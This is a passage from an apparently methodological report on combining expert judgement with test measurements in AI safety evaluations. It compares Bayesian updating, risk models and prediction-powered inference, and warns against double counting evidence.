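Voting does not solve the problem if the experts have different standards, as the three psychiatrists did when they rated chatbots' boundaries. Rating more answers doesn't help either, because it only makes each expert's own rate more precise. If the evaluator treats the two experts as a random sample of all possible experts, the standard error of the 7% rises from 1.4 to about 2.4 percentage points. That figure is rough, because two people are too few to show how widely experts vary. Reporting the corrected rate under each expert's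 standard, 5% and 9%, is more informative, because the decision-maker can see whether the two rates would lead to different decisions.

The other two methods also hide disagreement when evaluators average the experts' estimates too early. If the 10% specialist and the 1% expert agreed on a compromise before the test, nobody would see that their final estimates would have differed by a factor of more than three. Murray and colleagues simulate one expert at a time, which is better because the spread between experts remains visible in the final distribution.

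### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | An expert's estimate and its worth in trials; test results | The tests are independent and resemble real use, or the weight corrects for the difference | A best estimate with a range |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | One or two statements the expert can defend; test results | The statements are true | A worst-case value |
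| Risk model | Scenarios, data from before AI, benchmark results and many expert estimates | Experts can translate test scores into attackers' success | A distribution of harm |
| Prediction-powered inference | An automated judge and a random sample of expert ratings | The experts' ratings are correct | A corrected rate with a standard error |

Prediction-powered inference relies least on untested judgement, but it can only correct measurements of things that experts can recognise when they see them. Risk models estimate what governments and developers most want to know, but those estimates rest mostly on judgement. A developer could combine the methods, for example by putting a corrected rate of harmful answers into a risk model, as long as the model also includes the uncertainty in that rate.

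### Reporting judgement and measurement separately

Evaluators should publish the expert's estimate and the test result before combining them, because the combined figure can hide a conflict between the two. Before the test, the specialist's Beta(2, 18) implied only a 2.4% chance that the filter would block all 100 requests, while the optimistic expert's view implied a 50% chance. The result therefore suggests that either the specialist's estimate was badly wrong or the tests were too easy. If the tests were too easy, the specialist's combined estimate of 1.7% is far too low, and readers who see only that number have no reason to doubt it.

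Separate figures also let readers apply their own weights. A regulator who thinks the tests were unrealistic can count them at a quarter weight and get 4.4%. If someone later finds a fault in the tests, the evaluator can remove their results without guessing what the expert thought beforehand.

The order also matters when modellers check a risk model against an uplift trial, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. Once they have adjusted the model to fit the trial, its agreement with that trial is no longer evidence that the model is right.

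### Double counting

Separate reporting works only if the judgement doesn't already reflect the measurement. Suppose the specialist has seen the 100 clean tests and reasonably lowered the estimate to 1.7%, with as much confidence as 120 trials would justify. An evaluator who doesn't know this adds the tests again and gets 2/220, or 0.9%, and the upper limit falls from 3.9% to 2.1%. The filter looks almost twice as safe only because the same tests were counted twice.

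Double counting gets worse with a panel of experts. Suppose three specialists each have a Beta(2, 18) prior based on independent experience, then see the same 100 tests, which find no failures. Pooling their priors and counting the tests once gives an estimated failure rate of 6/160, or 3.8%. Treating their updated views as independent counts the tests three times and lowers the estimate to 6/360, or 1.7%.

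Double counting is hard to avoid because experts need evidence to form a view, and in AI much of that evidence is published test results and incidents. One expert in the malware workshop reasonably argued that the easiest task was probably within reach of existing AI, so a large effect should already be visible in the real world. But if the modellers later lowered the same estimate because attacks had not increased, they would be counting the lack of an increase twice.

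It can also happen with automated judges. Suppose the 200 answers reach the experts with the judge's verdicts attached, and the experts defer to the judge on four of the seven harmful answers that it missed. They now flag 5% of the sample, so the corrected rate falls from 7% to 5%. The standard error also falls, from 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points, which makes the worse estimate look more precise. Tuning the judge on the same 200 answers would have a similar effect, because the judge would then agree with the experts more often on the sample than on the remaining answers.

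The simplest precaution is to record the experts' estimates before they see the results. When that is impossible, the evaluator can ask each expert which tests and incidents influenced the estimate, and leave those out of the later calculation. If the experts have already taken all the results into account, their estimate is the combined estimate, and the evaluator should report it as such without adding the test results again.
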